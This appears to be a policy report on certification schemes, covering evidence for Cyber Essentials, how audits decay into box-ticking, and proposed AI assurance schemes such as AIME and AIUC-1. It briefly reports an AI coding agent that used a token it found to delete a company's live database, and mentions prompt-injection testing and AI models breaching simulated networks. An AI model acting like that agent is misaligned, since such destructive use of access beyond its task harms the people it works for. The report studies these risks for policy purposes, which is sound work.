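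There seems to be no published figure for how many certificate holders know about the free cover. Surveys of cyber insurance generally suggest that quite a few might not. A feature in Assured (2025) cites a government study in which 20% of those in charge of information security did not know whether their organization had a policy. In the *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), which Ipsos carried out for DSIT, 13% of businesses did not know what cyber insurance they had. Those were medium-sized and large businesses, which are more likely than a twelve-person firm to have someone responsible for knowing this.

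### How selection could produce the same 92%

The bigger difficulty is the selection effect. Careful firms may be more likely to apply for a certificate, and they would have had fewer incidents anyway, so a difference that existed before certification can look like a result of it.

The certificate's effect depends on how many claims certified firms would have made without it. Suppose, as an invented example, that uncertified firms make 2 claims per 100 firms a year and certified firms make 0.16, which is 92% fewer. If the certified firms would also have made 2 without the certificate, it prevented 92% of their claims. But if they were already careful and would have made only 0.4, the certificate reduced their claims by 60%, and the rest of the gap existed before they were certified.

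The true effect is even smaller because some certified firms forget they are insured and don't claim. If certified firms claim for only half of their insured incidents, 0.16 claims represent 0.32 incidents, which is 20% less than 0.4.

| Certified firms' situation | Incidents per 100 firms a year without the certificate | Incidents with it | True reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk as uncertified firms, and they claim every time | 2 | 0.16 | 92% |
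| Same risk, but they claim half the time | 2 | 0.32 | 84% |
| Already safer, and they claim every time | 0.4 | 0.16 | 60% |
| Already safer, and they claim half the time | 0.4 | 0.32 | 20% |
| At higher risk, and they claim every time | 3 | 0.16 | 95% |

The insurer would see the same 92% in all five cases, but the benefit to the buyer varies widely. In the first row, 100 certificates prevent 1.84 incidents a year. At the £440 fee for a firm of twelve, that is about £24,000 in fees per incident prevented. In the third row, they prevent 0.24 incidents a year, at about £183,000 each. A certificate has other uses, such as winning contracts, and an incident can cost far more than the insurer pays out. Still, a government deciding whether to push a million small firms through a scheme would want to know which row applies.

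Selection can also hide a benefit, as in the last row. In the DSIT evaluation, 35% of users gave government contracts as their main reason for first getting certified. These firms may hold personal data that attracts criminals, and they didn't necessarily apply because they were careful.

### Which row is closest?

The best evidence comes from DSIT's evaluation, in which Pye Tait asked certified firms how fully they would have put each control in place if they had never joined the scheme. On a scale of one to ten, the averages ran from 8.4 for secure configuration, user access and updates to 9.2 for firewalls. If these answers are taken literally, most of these firms would have had most of the protection anyway, and the certificate added little.

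Firms' claims about what they would have done without certification probably shouldn't be taken quite literally, because, as DSIT points out, people tend to overestimate what they would have done unprompted. One large private business in the interviews discovered through Cyber Essentials that it had 500 to 600 machines near the end of their supported life, and its representative said that nobody would otherwise have kept an eye on them. By contrast, the lighting manufacturer Marl International found during its self-assessment that it already met about 90% of the requirements.

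Low uptake also makes selection bias likely. Only 0.2% of British businesses with fewer than ten staff hold the certificate, and 3.8% of those with 10 to 49. Certified firms probably differ from others of the same size. They may be more careful, more exposed to attack or more dependent on government work.

Organizations differ persistently in how often they suffer harmful incidents. The Ipsos survey interviews the same organizations repeatedly. Among those that had suffered a harmful incident by their first interview, 57% reported another at the second, while 16% of those with no incident at first reported a harmful one later. The survey covers medium-sized and large organizations and wealthy charities, and some of the difference may come from how well they notice incidents. Still, if risk varies threefold or more between groups of firms, a comparison that ignores prior risk could easily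 be very inaccurate.

The true effect of the certificate is probably well below 92%. It is probably above zero, because some firms fix things they would otherwise have left alone. The published data don't allow a more precise estimate.

### Opinions and outcomes in the government's evaluation

Between October and December 2023, Pye Tait surveyed 606 current or former users of Cyber Essentials and 516 organizations that had never been certified. Most of the favorable results are opinions. 82% of users were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats, and 91% said the scheme had made them more confident of being protected in an attack. Cafcass, which advises family courts in England, believes multi-factor authentication has probably reduced successful attacks on it.

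Organizations that had never certified were about as confident in their own security as certified ones. DSIT attributes this to overconfidence among the uncertified and advises caution with their answers. That seems fair, but certified firms are probably prone to the same bias, particularly after paying for a certificate.

The sampling is another reason for doubt. Certification bodies emailed the survey to their own clients, and nobody knows how many received it. For the comparison group, interviewers phoned 8,845 organizations, and 6% took part. The researchers weighted the comparison group to resemble the users by size and nation but did not match the groups in any other way.

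The evaluation didn't measure whether certified firms suffered fewer successful attacks. It used "other measures" on the grounds that attacks may be rare in any one organization and firms are reluctant to disclose them. Its closest measure of outcomes was a question asking users whether cyber incidents had fallen since they began using Cyber Essentials to manage risk in their supply chain. Of these users, 8% said yes, 35% had noticed no reduction and 57% found it too difficult to say.

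That result isn't evidence that the scheme fails. A small firm with a handful of suppliers might see no incidents in the year before certification or the year after, so it would notice no change. But the result is much weaker than the opinions reported alongside it, and it shows how little an individual customer can learn from experience about whether certificates work.

### Why certified firms report more attacks

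Some comparisons even show worse results for certified organizations. DSIT cites research by Britain Thinks, a polling company, in which 50% of certified organizations said they had been targeted in the past year, compared with 24% of organizations that had never been certified.

Certified firms probably report more incidents because they notice more of them. One large non-governmental organization told the evaluators that it now saw more incidents but that fewer got through. Certified firms may also be bigger targets. Both explanations are plausible, but they imply that certified firms differ from others in awareness and exposure, and those differences could also distort the insurance figure.

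Some organizations also adopt the five controls because they have been attacked, so a survey taken at a single time will find good controls at organizations with bad histories. In the *Cyber security longitudinal survey*, organizations that had suffered an incident with real consequences were more likely to have improved their adherence to the controls by the next interview, while minor incidents had no clear effect. Following organizations over time should help with this problem, but the 2026 analysis takes incidents from the first interview and looks for later changes in security, so it wasn't designed to show whether the controls affect incidents.

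The most encouraging evidence comes from one of Britain's largest wealth managers, which asked its network of more than 2,800 independent businesses to certify to Cyber Essentials Plus. NCSC reports that cyber security incidents fell by around 80%. Asking the whole network, rather than relying on volunteers, avoids part of the selection problem. However, this is a before-and-after figure with no comparison group described, and the company may have made other security improvements at the same time. The businesses also went through a technical audit, so the result doesn't apply to the cheaper questionnaire. If the company published its yearly incident counts and the date each business certified, researchers could learn more from them than from another opinion survey.

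### Does the record survive attackers who use AI?

Most of the evidence for the scheme concerns attackers from before 2025. The flaws date from 2013 and 2014, the breaches from before mid-2024, and the insurance figures had reached 92% by October 2024. The scheme assumes that attackers use publicly known tools, and until recently unskilled attackers could do only a limited amount with them.

AI has weakened that assumption. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that the newest AI models could break into a simulated company network without human help. The test doesn't show how a small office with cloud email and multi-factor authentication would fare. But small firms used to have some protection because a skilled attacker's time was worth more than anything in their accounts, and that protection shrinks if software can do the same work cheaply.

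Some of the five controls will probably hold up better than others against attackers who use AI. The update control looks most vulnerable, because Cyber Essentials allows 14 days to install a critical update and an attacker with AI may need far less time to turn a published fix into a working attack. The flaws that Such and colleagues counted as partially mitigated are also a concern, because firms were still waiting for a fix. If AI finds flaws faster than suppliers repair them, firms will spend more time waiting. Suppliers can also use AI to find and repair flaws, so it isn't obvious whether they or attackers will gain more.

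Firewalls and secure configuration depend less on speed. If a firm has switched off a service it doesn't need, an attacker can't use a flaw in that service, even a newly discovered one. Multi-factor authentication still stops someone who has only a stolen password, but it is less effective when a message persuades an employee to approve the login. Organizations that Ipsos interviewed in 2025 said fraudulent messages were becoming harder to spot, possibly because of AI, and that staff had clicked on some of them despite training.

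The controls are still worth keeping even though attackers have improved, because attackers using cheap automation will presumably try the easy ways in first, and at more firms. The 92% figure reflects earlier attacks and should not be quoted as a forecast for 2027. Claims data from 2026 onwards would show whether the gap has narrowed, if the counts are published.

### What carries over to agents

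None of these percentages apply to AI agents, because they describe outsiders breaking in, and an agent already has a login. At PocketOS the agent used a valid token, so a firewall or a software update would not have stopped it. User access control is the most relevant of the five controls, but the earlier results don't show how well it would work for agents. It contributed least to mitigating flaws in the journal version by Such and colleagues, where the flaws were ones that an outsider could exploit.

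The method of Badva and colleagues carries over much better. Their fault trees separate conditions that were all necessary for an incident from conditions that were alternatives. The deletion at PocketOS required a token the agent could access, permission for that token to delete, and a system that deleted immediately. Removing any one of these would have prevented it. An agent scheme could build its list of controls by analyzing every well-documented incident this way and counting how often each control appears. With the few cases available now, the count would suggest candidates for the list but couldn't support a percentage.

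The breach study also strengthens the case for logging and backups, which Cyber Essentials leaves out. Both came up repeatedly as relevant measures once an attacker had got past the first defenses. They are relevant to AI agents because an agent operates inside those defenses as soon as it is deployed.

A new scheme could avoid some of the gaps in the British record by collecting the right information early. It could ask each applicant about incidents in the year before certification, which would give a rough idea of whether mainly careful firms were applying. If certification came with insurance, the insurer could remind certificate holders that they are covered and publish the number of policies and claims each year. A trial comparing similar firms that certify at different times would give stronger evidence.

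Even if the scheme works, certified firms could easily report more agent incidents than uncertified firms in its first year or two, much as Cyber Essentials users report more attacks. A firm that has just started keeping action logs will discover wrong payments and misdirected emails that an uncertified firm never notices. Comparing money lost or records that could not be restored would be less misleading than comparing the number of incidents reported, because firms tend to notice those losses with or without a log.

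## How does certification become box-ticking, and what prevents it?

Box-ticking means meeting the wording of a requirement without getting the protection it is meant to provide. The twelve-person firm might truthfully answer that a director approves every payment its agent makes, even though the director approves forty at once on Friday afternoon without opening any of them. The assessor passes the answer, and the firm still pays a false invoice.

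Certification can become box-ticking because the weakest firms want the badge most, because assessors depend on the firms they assess, because firms can pass by showing documents instead of working controls, or because firms relax once they have passed. Researchers have studied all but the last of these causes fairly directly, though in other industries and never with AI agents.

### When the worst firms want the badge most

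The insurance figures for Cyber Essentials may look good partly because careful firms choose to apply. But a badge that is easy to get may also attract dubious firms, because they gain much more from it than firms that everyone already trusts.

*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether websites with a privacy seal were more trustworthy than those without one. TRUSTe sold the seal for up to $7,999 a year, and sites displayed it on their registration and checkout pages. Edelman compared sites that held the seal with the rest of about half a million popular sites, using safety ratings from a company called SiteAdvisor. Its software gave each web form its own email address, counted the junk mail that followed, and checked downloads for spyware. By this measure, 5.4% of sites with the seal (50 of 924) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without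 it. The gap remained after Edelman allowed for popularity and type of site, and when the comparison covered only sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

A seal should raise a customer's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with about 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy sites. A customer who knew this should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

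TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's finding when an early version circulated, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something before it passed. Both claims may be compatible with Edelman's result, because TRUSTe's rules mostly covered what a site disclosed about its use of personal data and didn't limit how much email it sent. Registering at one certified site brought 485 emails a week. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, judged sites by SiteAdvisor's standards rather than TRUSTe's, but customers probably also took TRUSTe's seal to promise more than its rules required.

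A rival seal, BBBOnLine, did better, with three untrustworthy sites out of 287. It examined applicants in more detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. About seven untrustworthy sites would be normal for that many, but the difference was not statistically significant. The extra checking caused a backlog. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy seals when Edelman looked, and it later closed the program to new applicants.

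### Who pays the assessor

The best evidence on assessors' incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential there have had to submit a yearly audit by a private auditor, whom they choose and pay. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their license for false reports. Yet a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, and a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000. At that price, some auditors can't have been taking all the required samples.

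Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test an alternative. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system and left the others with the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
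- Engineering colleges that did not compete for these audits repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit when a recheck put them above it. The new system cut these false passes by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives, not from recruiting more honest auditors.

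The plants also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of closure or disconnection because the regulator reserved those penalties mainly for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Honest reports seem to have changed plants' behavior where a penalty was likely.

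The four parts were introduced together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had a separate effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody rechecks the work, an auditor can take a higher fee without reporting more accurately, and an auditor who must win the next contract still benefits from a reputation for leniency. They also warn that rechecks might work less well over time if the recheckers began colluding with auditors.

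Cyber Essentials already uses part of this arrangement, since a firm that applies through IASME's website pays IASME, which then pays the assessor's company. But a firm can also choose its own certification body and buy from it, as the Gujarat plants did. That doesn't mean British assessors file false reports, but nobody appears to have tested them in the same way.

### A shop built to fail

Card companies require businesses that handle card payments to meet a security standard called PCI DSS. Small online shops typically show that they meet it by completing a questionnaire and passing a quarterly automated external scan. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) tested the scans by building a fake online shop with 35 deliberate flaws, 29 of which an external scanner could in principle detect. They ran six commercial scanning services on it, fixed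 only what each service demanded, and scanned again until the shop passed.

All six services certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. The best service detected 21 of the 29 flaws and the worst detected seven. When the shop passed, between seven and about 25 flaws remained, depending on the service. Price was a poor indicator of quality. A service costing $2,995 a year left 18 flaws, while one costing $250 left 15.

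Some of this was probably due to lack of ability. Flaws in a shop's own code are hard to find from outside, and four general-purpose website scanners also missed most of them. But all six services detected that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database, an automatic failure under the industry's guidelines, and only two required a fix. Rahaman and colleagues point out that a strict service may lose customers who get tired of failing. The experiment didn't test that explanation, but it fits the database case better than lack of ability does.

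The questionnaire is even harder to check. The longest version for merchants has 340 questions, and a scanner could automatically verify the answers to only 31. Another 271 concern company policies and what the merchant's applications can do, which no outside scan can confirm. For about 91% of the answers, a small merchant's bank has to rely on the merchant's honesty and competence. A document can therefore replace a working control without anyone lying, because the merchant truthfully reports that a policy exists and nobody checks the database to see whether it is followed.

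Rahaman and colleagues then ran a less intrusive scan of 1,203 live websites that accept card payments, and 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification. The researchers assumed that most of the sites had passed a certification scan, because banks require one, but did not see the certificates.

The council that runs the standard told the researchers that it keeps changing its test sites so that scanning companies can't learn the answers. It also warns or removes scanning companies after feedback from their customers. This feedback will catch slow or rude service, but a merchant who passed too easily has little reason to complain.

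### Do firms relax once they have passed?

This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Edelman found that the untrustworthy share of TRUSTe's members rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. He had only current ratings and applied them to every earlier year, so the rise reflects which sites joined and left and can't show whether any site changed its behavior. The scan of live websites has a similar problem, because a flaw may have been there when the site passed or may have appeared afterward.

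Gujarat's pollution audits provide some evidence on whether organizations comply only for the audit. Plants knew the audit date and could have run their pollution controls just for that day, while the unannounced recheck typically came ten days later. Under the new system, only about 6% of readings were false passes, so most plants can't have been cleaning up for the auditor and then relapsing. But they knew a recheck was possible, and ten days is much shorter than the year a certificate lasts.

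Certified firms in Britain generally told DSIT's evaluators that they kept up with the requirements between renewals, and 71% agreed that the scheme had made them take security more seriously. Nobody inspected the firms to confirm that they kept up, but rechecking some in the second month of their certification and others in the eleventh, without notice, would show fairly cheaply whether they do.

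### The allegations against Delve

A dispute over Delve, an American start-up valued at $300 million, began in 2026 and involves several of these problems. Delve's software helps companies obtain security credentials such as a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor examines a service company's controls. In *Delve*, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused the company of hosting public "trust pages" that listed security measures its clients had never put in place. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), the writer is a former client, who also alleges that Delve generated fake reports and used supposedly American auditors that were fronts for foreign certification mills. Development Corporate relays a count in which 99.8% of 494 SOC 2 reports shared the same boilerplate, including its grammatical errors.

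Delve denies this, saying in its *Response to Misleading Claims* that it issues no compliance reports and only automates collecting information and meeting requirements. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, its founders, Kaushik and Kocalar, add that every compliance platform uses policy templates. Templates could explain why many clients' policies read alike, but they would not as easily explain identical test results if auditors had recorded them.

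Some facts are undisputed. Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory. Hills reports in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* that the accelerator's chief executive, Garry Tan, confirmed asking Delve to leave over a breakdown of trust. Kocalar described the departure as "parting ways". Infinity Compliance records that Kaushik apologized in April for operational gaps during rapid growth and promised free re-audits and a new network of auditors. 1 Smart Business Story's *The Delve Scandal* reports that several clients announced moves to rival platforms. None of this establishes that Delve fabricated anything, since a company might offer re-audits to calm its customers.

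Whoever is right, there is reason for suspicion when one company supplies the policy templates, collects the evidence and provides the network of auditors, because an auditor who finds too many faults risks losing a source of clients. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that liability for flawed certifications may fall on the companies that relied on them, which may include the firm that bought the certificate.

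### Why agents make paperwork easier

No study has measured box-ticking in a scheme for agents, but there are reasons to expect more of it.

A written policy used to be weak evidence of effort, because somebody had to write it. The twelve-person firm can now paste the questionnaire into a chatbot and, within a minute, get a well-organized policy on agent use and suitable answers to every question. A careless firm can do this as easily as a careful one, so by Edelman's test the customer learns almost nothing from the document. Longer policies won't help, because they take no more effort to produce.

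Settings also change after the assessor leaves. Suppose that on the day of the assessment, the firm's agent can make payments of up to £500. In December, someone raises the limit to £5,000 to clear a backlog and forgets to lower it. Firewall settings can change too, but staff in a small office rarely touch them, whereas they will adjust an agent whenever it gets in the way of their work.

The claim that "a human reviews the agent's actions" is easy to make and almost impossible to disprove from a form, because it is true in some sense if anyone ever glances at the screen. People who do review the actions also tire of approving them. A claim that the bank will not release a payment without a second person's login is much easier to check.

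### AIUC-1 and the insurer's incentive

The conflict-of-interest argument already applies to certification for agents. AIUC-1 is a framework for agent suppliers, launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the framework, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Outside auditors collect the evidence and write the reports, but AIUC accredits those auditors, and the supplier chooses among them. The supplier also decides which of its products to certify, since AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent".

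Zack Korman, a critic whom Zeltser cites, argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares it to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which charged the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings.

AIUC's founders reply that if AIUC certifies and insures a dangerous agent, AIUC pays when the agent does damage. Most certifiers could not give as good an answer. TRUSTe, for example, told users in its terms not to rely on its seals at all. Edelman proposed that certifiers face liability when they are careless, and an insurer that certifies has voluntarily accepted something close to that.

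The strength of the incentive depends on details that a customer would need to see. It is weak if AIUC passes most of the risk to other insurers, if many certified suppliers never buy a policy, or if the policies exclude the harm customers worry about. Fees also come in immediately, while claims may take years, and a young company may care more about growth than about later losses. An insurer can also protect itself by charging a risky client more instead of refusing the certificate, which doesn't protect the client's customers. AIUC could answer much of the criticism by publishing how many applicants it refuses and how often certified agents lead to claims.

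### Is a weak check better than none?

A shallow check is probably still better for the applicant than no check. In interviews for DSIT, certified firms said they had discovered weaknesses they had not known about, and 76% of users surveyed had taken precautions beyond the five Cyber Essentials controls. Even the worst service in the payment-card experiment made the researchers fix three flaws. The realistic alternative is often no check, since Cyber Essentials was the only outside assurance of security for 53% of users, and 72% of organizations that had never held it used no other security scheme or standard.

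Organizations with a more demanding certificate don't always cover the basics either. Of the 53 organizations in DSIT's survey that had ISO 27001, the management-system standard, but not Cyber Essentials, 42% met only some of the five controls. A short list at least makes everyone look at the same few controls.

Among Cyber Essentials users, 61% are more likely to choose a certified supplier, and 48% save time on their own checks when a supplier has the certificate. This benefits the customer if the certificate is informative, but otherwise the customer has given up a check that might have found a problem. A questionnaire that nobody verifies is therefore a good tool for a firm's own use but a poor basis for awarding contracts. A scheme could reasonably offer it for self-assessment without issuing a badge.

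### Safeguards with evidence behind them

The Gujarat trial supports the strongest measures against box-ticking. The scheme's operator, not the applicant, should choose the assessor and pay a flat fee high enough to cover the work. Someone with no stake in the result should recheck a random sample of certified firms without notice. Rechecking one firm in five raises the average cost of a certificate by a fifth of the cost of a recheck. The trial tested these measures as a package, so adopting only the cheapest one may not produce the same results.

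The operator should also test its assessors. This need not be expensive, since Rahaman and colleagues spent $1,198 on scanning services. In a scheme for agents, the operator could submit applications from an invented firm, with a £500 payment limit on the form and £5,000 in the screenshot, and see which assessors notice. It would have to change the faults each time. Assessors should be required to fail any applicant with a serious fault, because several scanning services found the open database and passed the shop anyway.

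Certifiers need to disclose the complaints they receive. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints between January 2003 and Edelman's study, and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Publishing the number of complaints, refusals and withdrawn certificates would make a record like that easy to notice.

The case for any particular remedy is weaker for firms that become less careful after passing. Requiring firms to report major changes, such as giving an agent access to a bank account, is sensible but depends on them remembering. Spreading the random rechecks across the year would help more, provided the operator suspends the certificate of any firm that fails one. In Gujarat, the plants that cut their pollution were those that had reason to fear a penalty.

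## What has already been tried for AI?

In November 2024 DSIT published a draft self-assessment for businesses that develop or use AI, but in February 2026 it announced that it would not go ahead with the assessment. The Federation of Small Businesses (FSB) has since asked for an AI scheme modelled on Cyber Essentials. AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, is already in use, but it mainly suits companies that sell agents.

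### What AI Management Essentials asked

DSIT's *AI Management Essentials* (2024), or AIME, has 54 multiple-choice questions in ten sections. DSIT aimed it mainly at start-ups and small and medium-sized firms. AIME covers how an organization manages AI, not the quality of any particular product. Firms would complete it themselves, with no outside check and no certificate. DSIT planned to add a rating for each section and a list of suggested improvements, but it consulted only on the questions.

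The ten sections come under three themes:

- Internal processes covers the firm's record of its AI systems, its AI policy, and fairness.
- Managing risks covers impact assessment, risk assessment, data management, bias and data protection.
- Communication covers how people can report problems, and what the firm tells outsiders about its systems.

The twelve-person firm with the invoice agent would have found the start easy, because it could record its only AI system in one line of a spreadsheet. After that it would have struggled. Its agent matches invoices that carry people's names, so it could well count as directly affecting individuals under the draft. The firm would then have to say whether it had a clear definition of fairness for matching invoices, and whether its risk assessments were designed to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results".

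One question for firms that buy AI from a supplier was whether they had records of "the full extent of the data" used to train it. Suppliers of the leading commercial models don't publish this information, so almost any small firm would have to answer no, however careful it was.

Answering no often let a firm skip the follow-up questions. A firm with nothing in place would have answered only 26 of the 54.

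The draft had no questions about what an AI system is allowed to do, such as whether it can pay, send or delete anything, who approves its actions, or how much it can spend. It also had none about backups. The closest questions were whether the firm had a process for repairing failures, whether it had decided in advance when it would stop using a system, and whether it had ensured that third parties could not interfere with any of its AI systems. The last would cover prompt injection, but the only possible answers were yes and no, and no firm can truthfully answer yes. PocketOS could have given good answers in every section and still left its agent able to read a file containing a token that could delete its live database.

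Much of this comes from how DSIT wrote the questions. It reviewed existing frameworks and chose three: ISO/IEC 42001 (the international standard for managing AI), a risk framework from the American standards agency NIST, and the EU's AI Act. It turned their common themes into questions and tested them in three pilots and three workshops. GCHQ, by contrast, had started from break-ins it had investigated. A list drawn from frameworks reflects the concerns of the organizations those frameworks serve. For example, the draft suggested involving the firm's "AI Ethics Officer", if it had one.

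### Why the government dropped it

The consultation ran until the end of January 2025 and drew 65 responses from businesses of all sizes, trade associations, professional bodies, academics and others. DSIT published its conclusions a year later in *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026).

The vast majority of respondents called the tool valuable, and nearly all liked the plan to turn it into an interactive decision tree based loosely on the readiness tool for Cyber Essentials. A group convened by the law firm Cripps thought the tool was a useful starting point in a familiar format. DSIT summarizes the answers in phrases like "some respondents" and "the vast majority", so it isn't clear how many small firms were among the critics.

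But respondents found some of the language too technical for people without AI expertise and some of the questions too subjective to answer meaningfully. Several thought that certain questions implied far more governance than a small firm needs. Firms that buy AI as a service pointed out that they often can't see a supplier's training data or internal processes. Others noted that some questions applied only to organizations that had developed or commissioned an AI system. A few doubted the value of asking how often a firm reviews its AI policy, since the quality of the review matters more than how often it happens. A firm that opens its policy twice a year and changes nothing can still give the best answer.

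DSIT had also asked about making the tool a requirement for companies that sell AI to the government. Respondents overwhelmingly agreed that this would encourage good practice. But they wanted some kind of audit to confirm companies' answers, and most accepted that the requirement could put small firms at a disadvantage.

DSIT said it dropped the tool mainly because the tool took the same approach to every size and type of organization, and so "struggled to meet the diverse needs of different users". It also conceded that the scope was too broad and pointed to existing support. It did not give the lack of an audit as a reason. It said its future guidance would cover only basic measures and would be for small and medium-sized firms that deploy AI.

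AIME failed despite having support. Respondents wanted it to be simpler but also to cover more, including ethics, staff training, monitoring after deployment and the law. Nobody could have satisfied both requests with one form. DSIT also had no threat model to help it turn down additions, as GCHQ had for Cyber Essentials.

A scheme limited to small deployers whose AI can act would avoid most of these complaints. It would need no questions about training data and would have little use for separate developer versions. However, it wouldn't address firms that use AI to reject job applicants unfairly, which may do more harm than an agent that pays an invoice twice. Equality and data protection law already applies to those rejections, and a general questionnaire would probably miss them too, since a firm that hasn't noticed its bias will give the same answer as an unbiased firm.

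### The proposal for a Responsible AI Essentials certificate

The FSB revived the idea four months later, in June 2026. According to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), its policy director, Paul Wilson, told MPs that the government could create a "responsible AI essentials programme" similar to Cyber Essentials. Wilson hoped it would help firms set limits on how they use AI, perhaps get insurance, and then proceed with confidence. By the FSB's figures, 55% of small firms knowingly use AI and 27% worry about using it securely, ethically and responsibly.

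The FSB made the request formally in July, in its report *The Confidence Code*. According to Business News Wales' *UK Government's AI Reset 'Must Build Trust Among Small Firms'* (2026), the FSB wants a government-backed certificate, vouchers for adopting AI safely, clearer guidance and training, and standardized "model cards" on which suppliers would state how they use customers' data and who is responsible when something goes wrong. The government had not promised anything like the certificate in its response on AIME, which committed it only to working on guidance.

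Model cards would deal with one of AIME's worst problems. Thousands of small firms would no longer each have to ask the same few suppliers the same questions, and an assessor could read the card instead of relying on what an applicant remembers of a contract.

The FSB's scheme has a different purpose from a baseline for agents, though. The FSB wants firms to use AI more, which it estimates could add £42 billion a year to the economy, and it sees worry as the obstacle. Many of the worries have nothing to do with agents. Wilson's example was a fashion business that gave up on using AI to design T-shirts because it could not tell whether the customer, the AI supplier or the business itself would own the design. No certificate can settle that, because it is a question of law. A scheme that tried to reassure firms about copyright, liability, ethics and security all at once would probably become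 as broad as AIME.

CyberSmart, which sells cyber security to small firms, proposes a narrower certificate in its response, *AI Essentials*. The certificate would state only that an organization has basic controls for approving AI systems, protecting its information and staying in control of what the systems can do. CyberSmart might well profit from a new certificate, but parts of its design are good, and the design is more detailed than anything Wilson told the committee.

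The best part is that the questions would depend on what a firm's AI can do. Only a few would apply to a writing assistant that handles nothing sensitive, and more would apply to a system that can search internal records, remember past work, run code or change business systems. AIME's respondents had asked for separate paths according to a firm's size and role, but capability is a better way to divide firms. A sole trader whose agent can empty a bank account needs more controls than a 200-person firm that uses AI to polish its emails. Capability is also easier to establish than whether a product is an "assistant" or an "agent", because a firm can look up the product's permissions.

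CyberSmart reports that the FSB favors self-assessment with an independent audit. CyberSmart itself suggests that an assessor review the answers and selected evidence, and test systems only if they have sensitive access or can take actions with serious consequences. The invoice agent would clearly qualify for testing. Firms could add new AI tools during the year without seeking a new certificate if they assessed each tool themselves. This is practical, but it means a firm could make its riskiest change of the year without any outside review.

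CyberSmart also proposes a free toolkit for firms that are not ready for a certificate. Its three levels begin with simple rules for company data and end with limits, approvals and logs for AI that takes actions. A small firm may get its first agent by changing one setting in its email software, and it would then need the last level before it had finished the first. The order makes more sense for firms that move slowly from chatbots to agents.

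### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

AIUC-1 applies to specific agents, and the company behind it, AIUC, tests them. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by the first audit firm authorized to assess against it, describes six areas:

- Data and privacy covers leaks, access to customers' data, and training on that data without permission.
- Security covers prompt injection and other attempts to manipulate the agent.
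- Safety covers harmful output, including human review of output that the system has flagged.
- Reliability covers invented answers and unauthorized use of tools.
- Accountability covers who owns the agent, who approves it and what happens when it fails.
- Society covers serious misuse, such as cyberattacks and threats to national security.

The process usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first looks for gaps and helps the applicant close them. It then attacks the agent with realistic tests, including planted instructions and attempts to provoke unsafe actions. An auditor then reviews the evidence. AIUC both helps the applicant and tests its agent, which adds to the conflicts of interest that critics have already raised. After certification, AIUC tests the agent again every quarter, according to Schellman.

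CFO Dive reports that the accounting firm KPMG put one of its own agents through more than 900 tests, which KPMG says revealed no critical or major vulnerabilities. Because testing is quarterly, if a supplier replaces the model, someone should test the new one within about three months.

A twelve-person firm could hardly use any of this. Sensiba, another audit firm, reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, but the small firm rents its agent and has never seen the code. It also could not spare anyone for weeks of preparation. It would bear the whole cost of an audit covering one mailbox and one bank account, whereas a supplier can spread the cost over all its customers. If the agent failed the tests, only the supplier could retrain the model.

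The AIUC-1 certificate holders that KPMG names include Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable, all of which sell AI products. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, added AIUC-1 to its public registry so that large companies could identify certified providers. Schellman recommends the certificate both to enterprises that build agents and to those that deploy them, and KPMG certified an agent it had built itself. But KPMG advises companies to decide which agents need independent certification based on risk, and KPMG has far more staff to make that judgement than a small office does.

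Cursor, which is on the list, was the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database. It may have been certified only afterwards, so the incident doesn't show that the certificate failed. But AIUC could have tested Cursor perfectly and still not known that one customer had left a powerful token in an unrelated file. A supplier's certificate can show a small firm that the agent resists many known tricks, but somebody still has to check what the agent can access at that firm.

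A baseline for deployers could accept AIUC-1 certification, or something like it, as evidence about the supplier's part, much as a Cyber Essentials applicant relies on a cloud provider's written commitments. It should not require such certification, at least for now. If only a few products are certified, a requirement would push small firms towards the suppliers that can afford the process, and their products may not be any safer in a small office.

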